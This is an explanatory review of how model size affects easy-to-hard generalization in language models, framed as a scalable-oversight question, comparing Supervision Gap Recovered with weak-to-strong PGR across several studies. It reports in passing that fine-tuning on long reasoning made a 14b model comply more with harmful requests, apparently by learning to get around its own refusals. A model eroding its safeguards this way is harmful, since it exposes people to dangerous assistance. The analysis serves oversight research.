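# How model size affects the gap between language models trained on easy problems and on hard ones

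## What the gap is and how it is measured

Easy-to-hard generalization is a language model's performance on hard test problems after training only on easy ones. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a large body of text, then train it further on labelled examples, which are questions paired with answers that somebody has marked as correct. This second stage is difficult when the questions are so hard that people disagree about the answers, get them wrong or charge a lot to provide them. If a model trained on high-school physics handled college physics about as well as one trained on college physics, a shortage of good college-level labels wouldn't matter much.

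The gap is the difference in performance between a model trained on easy problems and the same model trained on hard ones. It is still unclear how this gap changes as models get larger. Researchers treat the question as part of scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model a good training signal when it is difficult to tell whether its outputs are right.

### Why anyone would train on easy problems

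Hard questions are expensive to collect. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of 2,500 expert-level questions for testing language models. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, along with co-authorship, and drew on nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Ordinary hard training data would probably cost less, because these questions were meant for a test and the best models of the day had to get every question wrong. Hard questions are also scarcer in everyday collections. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college-level ones across five science and mathematics subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

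The answers to hard questions are also less reliable. Hase and colleagues note that people who have a physics PhD or are working towards one can be wrong as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialized physics problems. For the expert-level exam, Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. In their later audit of the public questions, the expert disagreement rate was 15.4%. The rate was about 18% on a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

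Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then checked all 2,500 questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions were to the written solutions, which the scoring ignores, so the other 1,832 questions didn't necessarily have wrong answers. Where the question or the answer itself needed fixing, current models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repair, because many of their apparent mistakes had been errors in the answer key.

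How much wrong labels harm training is less settled. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses when 20–30% of labels are wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, while Meta's Llama models started to get worse at 50%. Neither paper suggests that wrong labels help, and correct labels are easier to get for easy problems.

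### One model, three conditions

The basic experiment starts from a single model and compares three versions of it on the same hard questions.

The unsupervised baseline is a model that answers without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot. On a multiple-choice test, its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The easy-trained model gets labelled easy examples, such as high-school questions, and the hard-trained model gets labelled hard ones, such as college questions. The experimenters then score all three on college questions kept out of the training data.

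The two training sets have to be the same size, or the comparison would mix up difficulty with quantity. This keeps the experiments small. Hase and colleagues used at most ten examples when they put them in the prompt and 160 in their main training runs, because they had only 603 college questions and needed to keep most of them for testing. They also had to choose cutoffs for easy and hard. For GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, they counted problems with two or three solution steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard, and left out the ones in between.

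Whichever dataset is used, training the hard-trained model and scoring the results both require correct labels for hard problems. The experiment therefore only works on problems that people have already managed to label, which makes it a stand-in for the cases that motivate it. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as open scientific problems.

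### The share recovered and the gap remaining

The supervision gap is the accuracy of the hard-trained model minus that of the unsupervised baseline. It is the most that the hard labels bought. Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), the measure that Hase and colleagues introduced, is the share of that benefit which easy labels also deliver:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. If a model gets 50% of them right with no training examples, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, the supervision gap is 10 points, easy training recovers 8 of them, and the SGR is 80%. An SGR of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones, and 0% means that they didn't help at all. The ratio can also exceed 100% if easy training beats hard training, or fall below 0% if easy training makes the model worse than it was with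 no examples.

The remaining gap is the accuracy of the hard-trained model minus that of the easy-trained one, which is 2 points in this example. For one model, the share and the remaining gap give nearly the same information, but across models they may not change together. The table compares the example with two invented larger models.

| | Unsupervised | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | Supervision gap | SGR | Remaining gap |
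|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 50 | 58 | 60 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Larger model A | 70 | 73 | 74 | 4 | 75% | 1 |
| Larger model B | 50 | 77 | 80 | 30 | 90% | 3 |

Going from the smaller model to model A, the share recovered falls and yet the remaining gap halves. Model A already knows most of what the examples could bring out, so there is little left to recover and little left to lose. With model B it goes the other way. Easy training recovers a larger share, but of a benefit three times the size, and the shortfall in points grows. The arithmetic behind both cases is short:

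Remaining gap = (1 − SGR) × supervision gap

A trend in SGR alone therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a developer loses by skipping the hard labels. The decision whether to pay for those labels should depend mostly on that loss in percentage points. SGR is more useful for judging how well training carries over from easy problems to hard ones, but when the supervision gap is small, small measurement errors change the ratio greatly.

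### A second ratio with a different baseline

Another line of experiments asks a neighbouring question and reports a ratio that looks almost identical. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves, so they let a small model stand in for the people. They trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples. They trained a larger model, the student, on those partly wrong labels. For a ceiling they trained the larger model on the true labels instead. When the student outperforms its supervisor, they call it weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it as Performance Gap Recovered (PGR):

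PGR = (Student − Weak supervisor) / (Student trained on true labels − Weak supervisor)

The open-source research group EleutherAI points out in its replication that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, errors included, would have a PGR of 0. A PGR of 1 means that a student trained on the faulty labels did as well as one trained on perfect labels.

PGR and SGR differ mainly in the baseline they subtract. PGR subtracts the weak supervisor's score, while SGR subtracts the strong model's zero-shot score. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong model scores 70 zero-shot, the student reaches 78 and the ceiling is 80. PGR is then 18 points out of 20, or 90%. If we treat the student as the easy-trained model, SGR is 8 points out of 10, or 80%. PGR is higher because it includes the 10 points by which the large model's zero-shot score already exceeds the small model's score.

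Those 10 points matter more when training does little. A student that learned nothing at all from its labels and stayed at 70 would still get a PGR of 50%, with an SGR of 0%. Hase and colleagues chose the zero-shot baseline for this reason, having seen untrained strong models far outperform trained weak ones. The two baselines also behave differently as models grow. With the weak supervisor held fixed, a bigger student usually starts further ahead of it, and PGR can rise without the labels having done any more work. The zero-shot baseline moves up along with the model. (Where the strong model scores below the weak supervisor before training, which can happen on an unfamiliar kind of task, SGR comes out as the more flattering number.)

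The two kinds of experiment also use different labels. Easy-to-hard experiments use a few correct labels, none of them for hard problems. Weak-to-strong experiments use many labels, some of them wrong, that cover both easy and hard problems. The errors depend on the question, and Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to cope with than evenly scattered ones, because a student model can learn the pattern behind them. A PGR from one paper and an SGR from another are therefore not directly comparable, even when both are 80%.

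### What counts as larger, as training and as hard

Model scale is commonly measured in parameters or in pretraining compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a "70b" model has 70 billion of them. Pretraining compute is the amount of calculation used in the first stage of learning from text. EleutherAI uses a rough rule that compute grows with the square of the parameter count, because compute grows with parameters times the amount of text, and developers increase the text in step with the parameters. By that rule, the tenfold range from 7 to 70 billion parameters that Hase and colleagues covered is about a hundredfold range in compute, though it would be only tenfold if every size were trained on the same amount of text. Burns and colleagues covered a factor of ten million in compute, which by the same rule is roughly a factor of 3,000 in parameters. Neither measure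 is the same as capability, since a recent small model can outperform an older large one.

"Training" covers several procedures in this literature, and they intervene to very different degrees.

- Prompting with examples, also called in-context learning, changes nothing inside the model. The experimenter places a handful of solved questions in front of the new one.
- A linear probe leaves the model frozen too. The experimenter records the model's internal activations for each possible answer and fits a simple weighted sum to pick out the correct one.
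- Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, or a small set of added ones, so that the labelled answers become more probable. With 160 examples, Hase and colleagues made only about a dozen such adjustments.
- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own attempts and rewards the ones that reach the right answer. In the variant that *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) describes, GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and the algorithm scores each attempt against the average of the group. If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the problem teaches nothing.

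The usual explanation of why easy training might work is that it brings out what the model already learned in pretraining. Hase et al. and Burns et al. both rely on this explanation. It fits prompting, since ten examples in a prompt can hardly teach a model college physics. It applies less obviously to long reinforcement learning runs, so a result for prompting may not hold for them.

A problem can be hard for people or hard for models. Measures of human difficulty include school grade, an expert's rating and the number of steps in a worked solution. Model difficulty is based on how well models do. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) lets the model try each problem 12 times and calls it hard if one to four attempts succeed and easy if nine to eleven do. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) instead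 uses a statistical method called Item Response Theory to estimate difficulty from models' answers. These measures don't agree well, and Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations even among their own seven. Human difficulty seems the right measure for a question about what people can label. Model difficulty is harder to interpret when each model sorts the problems for itself, because the same problem can be hard for a small model and easy for its larger successor.

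### Four ways the trend could go

Hase and colleagues looked at scale because AI may come to outperform human experts, and they wanted to know whether supervising it gets harder as that happens. This question has four possible answers.

The share of the gap recovered could rise with model size. Larger models would then learn more from the same easy labels, and people could keep labelling what they understand while the models closed more of the gap themselves. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) provides weak evidence for this. It found that larger models gained more from identical training data, but it tested transfer to other subjects, not specifically to harder problems. This would be the best of the four outcomes for supervision, because the method would improve as people needed it more.

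The share of the supervision gap that easy labels recover could also stay flat as models grow, which is what Hase and colleagues reported. This is reassuring because easy labels keep their relative value, but the absolute loss can still change. If the share stays at 80%, training on easy labels falls 2 points short of training on hard ones when the supervision gap is 10 points, and 6 points short when it is 30.

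A falling share would be worrying because easy labels would lose their value as models moved beyond what people can check, and good results on today's models would be a poor guide to later ones. Burns and colleagues found that PGR fell with student size on chess puzzles but rose on language tasks, so a decline can happen in practice, at least for their ratio. If the share did fall, developers would need better ways to judge hard answers directly, such as having other models criticize them or splitting a problem into parts that a person can check.

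The last possibility is that training on easy problems transfers little to much harder ones at any model size, as *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* concludes. Increasing model size would then neither help nor hurt this approach. At every stage, somebody would have to pay to label problems close to the difficulty that matters.

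## The view that the share stays flat: science exams from 7 to 70 billion parameters

The strongest evidence for a flat trend comes from the paper by Hase and colleagues that raised the question. Llama-2-70b, the largest of the language models Meta released in 2023, did about as well on college exams with ten high-school questions in its prompt as with ten college questions. Two smaller versions of the model gave much the same result, which is the basis for the claim of a flat trend. Several earlier experiments had found that hard examples worked better. The paper cites one in which BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, did worse at commonsense reasoning after training on easy examples than after training on hard ones. In another, GPT-3 models answered more trivia and mathematics questions correctly when the examples in the prompt were complicated.

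### Four datasets and seven measures of difficulty

Hase and colleagues used four public sets of questions. ARC contains science questions from American schools, for grades three to eight. They took MMLU's high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. Both sets are multiple choice, and guessing gets about 25% right. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no trivia questions whose answers depend on several facts, and a model that always gave the more common answer would score 53.9%. GSM8k consists of grade-school math word problems without answer options, so guessing almost never works.

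The researchers measured difficulty in seven ways. Six use human judgement or simple features of the text: school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the kind of thinking required (from remembering a fact up to evaluating something), the number of reasoning steps, the length of the question and the length of the answer. For the seventh, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters attempted the questions, in some versions after varying amounts of training. The less probability they gave the right answer, the harder the question was rated. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the small models stand in for people who can't label the hardest problems. No dataset has all seven measures. As a check, the researchers tested Llama-2-70b, which got fewer questions right as difficulty rose on every measure except answer length on MMLU.

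Each prompt contained ten solved questions before the new one on ARC and MMLU, and eight on StrategyQA and GSM8k, because adding more brought little improvement. On StrategyQA and GSM8k, the examples usually included worked reasoning, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before answering. Linear probing and fine-tuning with QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, each used 160 examples.

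The researchers ran every experiment five times, each time with a different random selection of training examples. To get confidence intervals, they resampled both the test questions and the five runs 100,000 times, so the intervals reflect chance in the choice of both training examples and questions.

### What easy examples recovered at 70 billion parameters

The most detailed results are for Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues report that, on ARC questions sorted by school grade, the model got 83.1% of the hard questions right with no examples, 89.7% with easy examples and 89.9% with hard examples. The supervision gap is 6.8 points, and easy examples recover 6.6 of them. The table gives the SGR and its 95% interval for all six of the main comparisons. The remaining gaps can be calculated from the published accuracies.

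| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard examples and test questions | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | Remaining gap | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 0.2 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC | Expert rating 1 | Expert rating 3 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 0.1 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Thinking skill 1–2 | Thinking skill 4–5 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 0.0 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 53.5 | 53.6 | 0.1 | 97% ± 59 |
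| StrategyQA | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 66.2 | 68.3 | 2.1 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 reasoning steps | 6–11 steps | 23.7 | 28.2 | 4.5 | 79% ± 60 |

On the science exams, easy and hard examples worked almost equally well. On the two datasets that require several steps of reasoning, StrategyQA and GSM8k, easy examples worked less well than hard ones. The gap on GSM8k was 4.5 points, which means the easy-trained model solved about a sixth fewer of the hard problems. Complicated examples also worked better on these two datasets in the earlier GPT-3 experiment, so the old and new results may conflict less than they seem to.

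Hase and colleagues defend the GSM8k result by pointing out that easy examples did as well as hard ones over the whole range of problems, with 45.8% correct against 45.4%. But the easy-trained model kept up because it did better on the easy problems, getting 68.3% of them right against 62.3% for the hard-trained model, and that doesn't help someone who wants the hard problems solved.

The intervals vary widely in width. For ARC sorted by grade, the share lies between 86% and 106%, which is good evidence that easy examples are nearly as useful as hard ones. For StrategyQA it lies between −21% and 165%, so easy examples could be slightly harmful or far better than hard ones. The paper describes the results as statistically significant, but it tests only whether the share differs from zero, not whether easy examples are as good as hard ones. Even by that test, the StrategyQA result isn't significant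 at the usual threshold (p = 0.079), though the MMLU result is (p = 0.016). Adding easy and medium questions to the test set narrows the intervals to 100% ± 27 for MMLU and 87% ± 32 for StrategyQA, but they then no longer measure performance on hard problems alone.

The paper's summary figure, that easy examples recover 70–100% of the supervision gap, fits the prompting results best. On MMLU, the share recovered at 70 billion parameters was 98% with prompting, 69% with a linear probe and 74% with QLoRA. On GSM8k, it was 80% with prompting and 50% with QLoRA. The pattern was slightly reversed on ARC, where the probes and fine-tuned models had shares of 98% to 121%. So whether easy and hard examples are interchangeable on the college exams depends on the training method, even for a single model.

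The share also depends on how the questions are sorted by difficulty. Sorting by question length, the published accuracies give shares of 67% on ARC, 69% on MMLU and 43% on StrategyQA. Question length is a crude measure of difficulty, and these numbers are probably as noisy as the ones in the table. The oddest case is StrategyQA sorted by how well small models did. Llama-2-70b got 26.9% of the hard questions right without examples, 66.6% with easy examples and 83.6% with hard ones. The share is 70%, but the remaining gap is still 17 points. The first score is far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, because this way of sorting picks out questions on which small models tend to choose the wrong answer. Hard examples may have helped mainly by correcting that tendency.

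Where the remaining gap is small, the cost and accuracy of the training data can outweigh it. Hase and colleagues compared easy and hard training data under more realistic conditions, using linear probes on Llama-2-70b. When hard examples cost twice as much, spending the same budget on easy ones gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. In the first version of the paper, they name two exceptions, ARC sorted by thinking skill and StrategyQA, where hard data eventually caught up or pulled ahead. When hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, easy data gave better results on MMLU once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones. They ran these tests at only one model size, but the results make the practical argument for easy data stronger than the SGR figures do alone.

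### Three sizes of the same model

To see whether the share changes with size, the researchers ran one of these comparisons on all three Llama-2 models. They put ten high-school or ten college questions in the prompt and tested each model on college questions from MMLU.

| Model | Unsupervised | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | Supervision gap | SGR | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 31.2 | 35.8 | 35.4 | 4.2 | 110% | −0.4 |
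| Llama-2-13b | 38.0 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 1.6 | 75% | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-70b | 48.3 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 5.3 | 98% | 0.1 |

The remaining gap between easy-trained and hard-trained models stays under half a point in either direction, while hard-trained accuracy rises by 18 points from the smallest model to the largest. Increasing model size improved accuracy far more than any examples did. With no examples, the 70b model beat the hard-trained 13b model by almost 9 points.

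Hase and colleagues summarize the published results as an SGR near 100% at all sizes. That's fair for the smallest and largest models but generous for the middle one, at 75%. In the first version of the paper, they gave the three figures separately, as 109%, 75% and 97% (the small differences from the table presumably come from rounding), and concluded that scalable oversight does not get harder as models scale up. In the published version, they conclude only that easy supervision remains effective. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a blog post for the Allen Institute for AI, Hase (2024) expected easy training to stay about as good as hard training as models become more capable, at least "in settings like these".

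The dip at 13 billion parameters is probably noise. Neither easy nor hard examples helped that model much, so small errors change its SGR a lot. The remaining gap of 0.4 points is only two or three answers out of 603, and one more correct answer would move the model's SGR by about 10 percentage points.

But the same arithmetic makes it hard to be confident that the trend is flat. The published interval for the 70b model is 97% ± 59, or 38% to 156%. The remaining gap equals (1 − SGR) times the supervision gap of 5.3 points, so an error of 59 percentage points in the share changes it by about 3 points of accuracy. The remaining gap at 70b could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in favour of hard examples to 3 points in favour of easy ones.

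The paper gives no intervals for the two smaller models. If their errors in points are about as large as the largest model's, which seems reasonable because the test questions and number of runs were the same, the intervals are roughly ±75 percentage points for the 7b model and close to ±200 for the 13b model. These numbers would fit a share that fell from 100% at 7b to 60% at 70b or one that rose from 60% to 100%. Because all three models answered the same questions, some of the error may cancel when we compare them, but probably not enough to show whether the share changes with model size. Finding a reliable trend would require many more questions.

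Easy examples clearly help the 70b model, so the share hasn't fallen to zero by that size. A remaining gap of 10 points at 70b also looks very unlikely. These findings are useful to a developer deciding whether to buy college-level labels for a similar model, but they fall short of evidence that the share stays the same as models grow.

This evidence comes from one dataset and one training method, prompting on MMLU. That combination favours a flat result because it gave one of the highest shares at 70 billion parameters. At that size, the linear probe recovered 69% on MMLU and QLoRA recovered 50% on GSM8k, but these experiments don't show whether those shares were higher or lower at 7 billion. Those two cases would have been more informative tests for a trend, because their shares have room to move in both directions.

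### Mixtral and Qwen

Hase and colleagues also tested models from other developers. These comparisons show whether the result is specific to Llama, but they are less informative about size because the models also differ in their training data. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7b is also hard to place on a scale of parameter counts, since it uses only some of its parameters for each word it processes.

On the college questions from MMLU, Mixtral scored 48.6% without examples, 55.3% with high-school examples and 55.2% with college examples. For Qwen-72B and the chat version of Llama-2-70b, the gap between using high-school and college examples was half a point or less.

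On StrategyQA, with four examples in the prompt, the three models compare as follows.

| Model | Unsupervised | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | SGR | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 60.9 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 77% | 1.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 57.8 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 79% | 1.1 |
| Qwen-72B | 55.7 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 101% | −0.2 |

Llama and Mixtral look alike, and Qwen looks much better, but its result is suspect. Without examples, Qwen scored lower than the other two, but four examples raised its score by 29 points, compared with 4 to 6 for the others. Hase and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included StrategyQA, complete with written-out reasoning. If so, the four examples may only have prompted Qwen to use a format in which it had memorized the answers. Easy and hard examples would do that equally well, so the SGR would be about 100% even without any generalization from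 easy to hard.

The researchers couldn't rule this out for the other models either, because they couldn't check what was in the pretraining data. Nearly all research on open models has this problem. It matters for the trend because larger models tend to memorize more, and memorized answers would push the share towards 100%. The college scores of 31% to 54% suggest that the Llama models had not simply memorized MMLU, though they could have memorized parts of it.

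### Why the share might not depend on size

Hase and colleagues explain their results by elicitation, the idea that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already had from pretraining. A language model has learned to continue all kinds of text, including wrong answers, and examples with correct answers steer it towards correct continuations. The researchers speculate that the model may have an internal representation of whether a piece of text is true, and that the examples lead it to use that representation when answering. Such a representation should work the same way for a third-grade question and a college one.

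This would explain a flat trend. Suppose a model of some size has the knowledge to answer 54% of the college questions. If any set of correctly answered examples gets it to use that knowledge, easy and hard examples will both bring it to 54%, so the remaining gap will be zero and the SGR will be 100%. A larger model might have the knowledge to answer 70%. Both kinds of example would then bring it to 70%, and the SGR would stay at 100%. This also explains why the hard-trained model is the right ceiling. Hase and colleagues wrote in their first version that if a model can't answer a question, the ceiling should reflect that.

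However, this argument implies a share that is flat at 100%, and the estimates are 72% on StrategyQA and 79% on GSM8k. Given the intervals, these shortfalls could be noise. If they are real, hard examples must provide something on these datasets that easy ones don't. A GSM8k prompt made of hard problems contains solutions with six or more steps, which may lead the model to write longer solutions. Whether larger models have less need for such examples is an open question that elicitation alone doesn't answer.

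Hase and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of older work to pretraining, since Llama-2-70b had learned much more than earlier models before it saw any labelled examples. A model like BERT presumably had to learn more of the task from the examples, so it mattered which ones it got. There is therefore most reason to expect a flat trend where training on labelled examples teaches the model little.

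### Do the examples only teach the format?

A simpler explanation is that the examples only show the model the format of the test. A model that has never seen a labelled example may not pick one of the four options and stop. Any examples in the right layout would fix that, whatever their difficulty, so easy examples would appear to "recover" the benefit of hard ones. In the first version of the paper, Hase and colleagues argued against this explanation by pointing out that school questions from ARC, a different dataset, also helped with college questions from MMLU. This argument is weak because both datasets are multiple choice and the prompts had the same layout.

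For the published version, Hase and colleagues ran a proper control. They had ChatGPT write 90 trivial questions in the format of the two tests, 50 multiple-choice for MMLU and 40 yes-or-no for StrategyQA. One asks what we use to wash dishes, with a broom, a shovel, soap and a hammer as the options. Another asks whether cheese comes from a plant. They put these in the prompt in place of real exam questions, and this time the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

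| Model and test | Unsupervised | Trivial examples | Easy examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b, MMLU | 48.8 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7b, MMLU | 48.6 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 |
| Llama-2-70b, StrategyQA | 60.9 | 65.3 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7b, StrategyQA | 57.8 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 65.6 |

Easy examples beat trivial ones in all four rows, by 1.3 to 3.6 points. The researchers conclude that format alone doesn't explain the results. The best real examples were significantly better than the alternatives in three of four comparisons, and hard examples did not improve Llama's results on StrategyQA even though they had the right format. The researchers' conclusion seems correct, though limited.

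But trivial questions about soap and cheese produced between 55% and 75% of the improvement that easy exam questions did. For Llama on MMLU, easy examples added 5.2 points over no examples, and trivial ones added 3.9. The content of the examples therefore accounted for 1.3 points of the gain from easy examples and 0.9 points of the gain from hard ones.

The part of the supervision gap that comes from learning the format is almost by definition the same for easy and hard examples, so it pulls the SGR towards 100%. If it makes up most of the gap, a high SGR on MMLU partly reflects the multiple-choice format. The part that could reveal a difference between easy and hard examples is only about one percentage point, and these experiments can't reliably measure a difference that small. Llama scored 54.0% on MMLU with easy examples in this run, but 53.5% in the comparison across sizes, under what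 should be the same condition. That 0.5-point difference is larger than any of the remaining gaps in the size comparison.

The control covers only Llama-2-70b and Mixtral. Repeating it on the 7b and 13b models would be worthwhile, since the flat trend could have different causes. Easy questions may carry as much useful content as hard ones at every size, or models of every size may mainly need examples of the format, in which case the share would stay near 100% regardless of what else changed.

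### Later work on question answering

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the SGR comparison across model sizes on question answering, but two later papers are similar enough to be relevant.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cast doubt on the idea that easy training makes a model answer according to what is true. They trained a linear probe on a very easy task, judging statements that one number is larger than another, and applied it to harder tasks. One test used political statements that human labellers had labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the probe's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The same happened with nearly every other method they tried. In another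 test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8k problem. Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of the solutions.

Canavan and colleagues think that earlier experiments looked good partly because correctness is what stands out most to the model in the usual benchmarks. That's plausible for a science exam. Training on easy problems might draw out whatever feature is most prominent, which in an exam is correctness. The flat trend could be real for exams and still not hold for questions on which people have strong opinions or a reason to flatter.

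They ran those two tests only on Llama 3.1 8b, so a larger model might do better. There is slight evidence that it would. On the task of telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, the number-comparison probe scored 0.67 on the 8b model and 0.87 on the 70b model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that improvement isn't an SGR. A larger model might also separate the commands better without any training, so the share recovered may not have changed.

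The closest study to a replication is *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which covers seven Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 14 billion parameters and includes ARC and GSM8k among its six datasets. It differs from the original in most ways that could affect the result. The models had already been through instruction training, and the researchers fine-tuned all of their parameters and rated difficulty by which questions other models got wrong. The paper also omits each model's score on the difficulty level it trained on, so the published results lack the hard-trained ceiling needed to calculate an SGR.

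The later study concludes that easy training transfers little, so it disagrees with Hase and colleagues about how much such training achieves. The two papers are fairly close on the effect of size. In the later study, larger models got more questions right overall, but their improvement over the zero-shot baseline followed the same weak pattern as in the small models. Neither paper found that the effect of easy training changes much between a small model and one about ten times its size.

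## The view that larger models get more from easy supervision: fine-tuning and graders in mathematics

The flat result from Hase and colleagues comes mostly from prompts with ten examples, which give a large model little chance to learn more than a small one. Longer training gives the large model more chance to do so. If larger models learn more from the same easy problems, the share of the supervision gap they recover might rise with size, as PGR does on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues. The evidence for this view comes mainly from mathematics, where researchers have fine-tuned models on worked solutions and trained others to grade solutions.

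### The argument from capability

The argument runs as follows.

1. A larger model has picked up more of the skill that hard problems need during pretraining.
2. Worked solutions contain procedures as well as answers, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. A capable model learns to use these procedures, while a weak one copies their wording.
3. Easy and hard problems call for the same procedures, so a model can learn them from problems that people label reliably.
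4. The same easy data should therefore improve a larger model more on hard problems.

This conclusion is about accuracy. To conclude that SGR rises with model size, we would also have to assume that the benefit of training on easy problems grows faster with size than the benefit of training on hard ones.

### Four Qwen3 models and the same 20,000 problems

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* is the most direct test of whether larger models learn more from the same data. The researchers took Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned each on the same 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained each model on the full set eight times.

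The table shows accuracy before and after this training. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems, and AIME 2024 has 30 harder ones from an American high-school contest. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7b | 58.9 → 56.2 | 5.7 → 5.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 9.1 → 7.0 |
| 4b | 70.8 → 86.2 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 20.6 → 24.4 |
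| 8b | 76.8 → 90.1 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 29.1 → 31.0 |
| 14b | 77.8 → 95.1 | 14.7 → 66.0 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 37.5 → 55.1 |

On AIME, the gain rises steadily with size, from nothing at 1.7b to 51 points at 14b. Gains on the other tests are less regular. The 4b model gained 23 points on GPQA, slightly more than the 14b model, but it started below the 25% that guessing would give, so part of its gain probably came from learning to finish its answers. The 1.7b model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, so the paper's description of that model's gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark is too strong.

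Accuracy often dipped before it improved. The 14b model's GPQA score fell from 41.8% to 28.3% within the first 20 of 640 training steps, reached 49.0% after one pass through the data and ended at 63.3%. The 8b model was still 10 points below its starting score after one pass but finished 11 points above it. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that the training helped the 14b model and harmed the 8b one. The 1.7b model's scores on these four tests changed little in the second half of training, so more time on the same schedule probably wouldn't have helped it.

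### Learning a procedure or copying its wording

The researchers' explanation is that the larger models learned to reason from the solutions, while the smallest one learned to be long-winded. After training, the 1.7b model's answers to MATH500 problems averaged 16,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 5,300 for the 14b model. On one number theory problem, the 1.7b model found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space. The researchers also compared how well the two trained models predicted the text of 11 long solutions. The 14b model had its largest advantage on words like "wait", "alternatively" and "therefore", which often mark a change of approach or a conclusion.

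A few chosen cases and 11 solutions are weak evidence, but another comparison in the study supports the explanation. The researchers removed the exploratory reasoning from the training solutions and kept only the final write-up. The 14b model then gained only 5 points on MATH500 and 2 on AIME, and the 1.7b model gained less than a point on either. Removing the long reasoning therefore eliminated most of the size trend in mathematics.

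That makes the result less useful for oversight, because the long reasoning came from a model more than twice the size of the largest student, and a developer training the most capable model has no such teacher. Training on the long reasoning also made the 14b model more likely to comply with harmful requests. It complied fully with 20% of a set of them before training and 54% afterwards, compared with 23% after training on the short solutions. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to look for ways around obstacles, including its own reasons to refuse.

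Parameter count is also only a rough guide to which models benefit. The researchers trained some models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The 20b InternLM2.5, which started out weaker at mathematics, gained less than a point on MATH500 and AIME from this training. The 14b Qwen3 gained 14 points on MATH500 and 27 on AIME. This fits the premise that existing skill matters, but it means a larger model benefits more only if it is also more capable.

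The study doesn't sort its mathematics problems by difficulty and has no models trained on hard problems for comparison, so it doesn't show that larger models have a higher SGR.

### Training a grader on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) divided MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with five difficulty levels, into easy problems (levels 1–3) and hard ones (levels 4–5). They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a grader trained on easy problems might still work on hard ones. Their method has four steps.

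1. Fine-tune a solver on worked solutions to easy problems.
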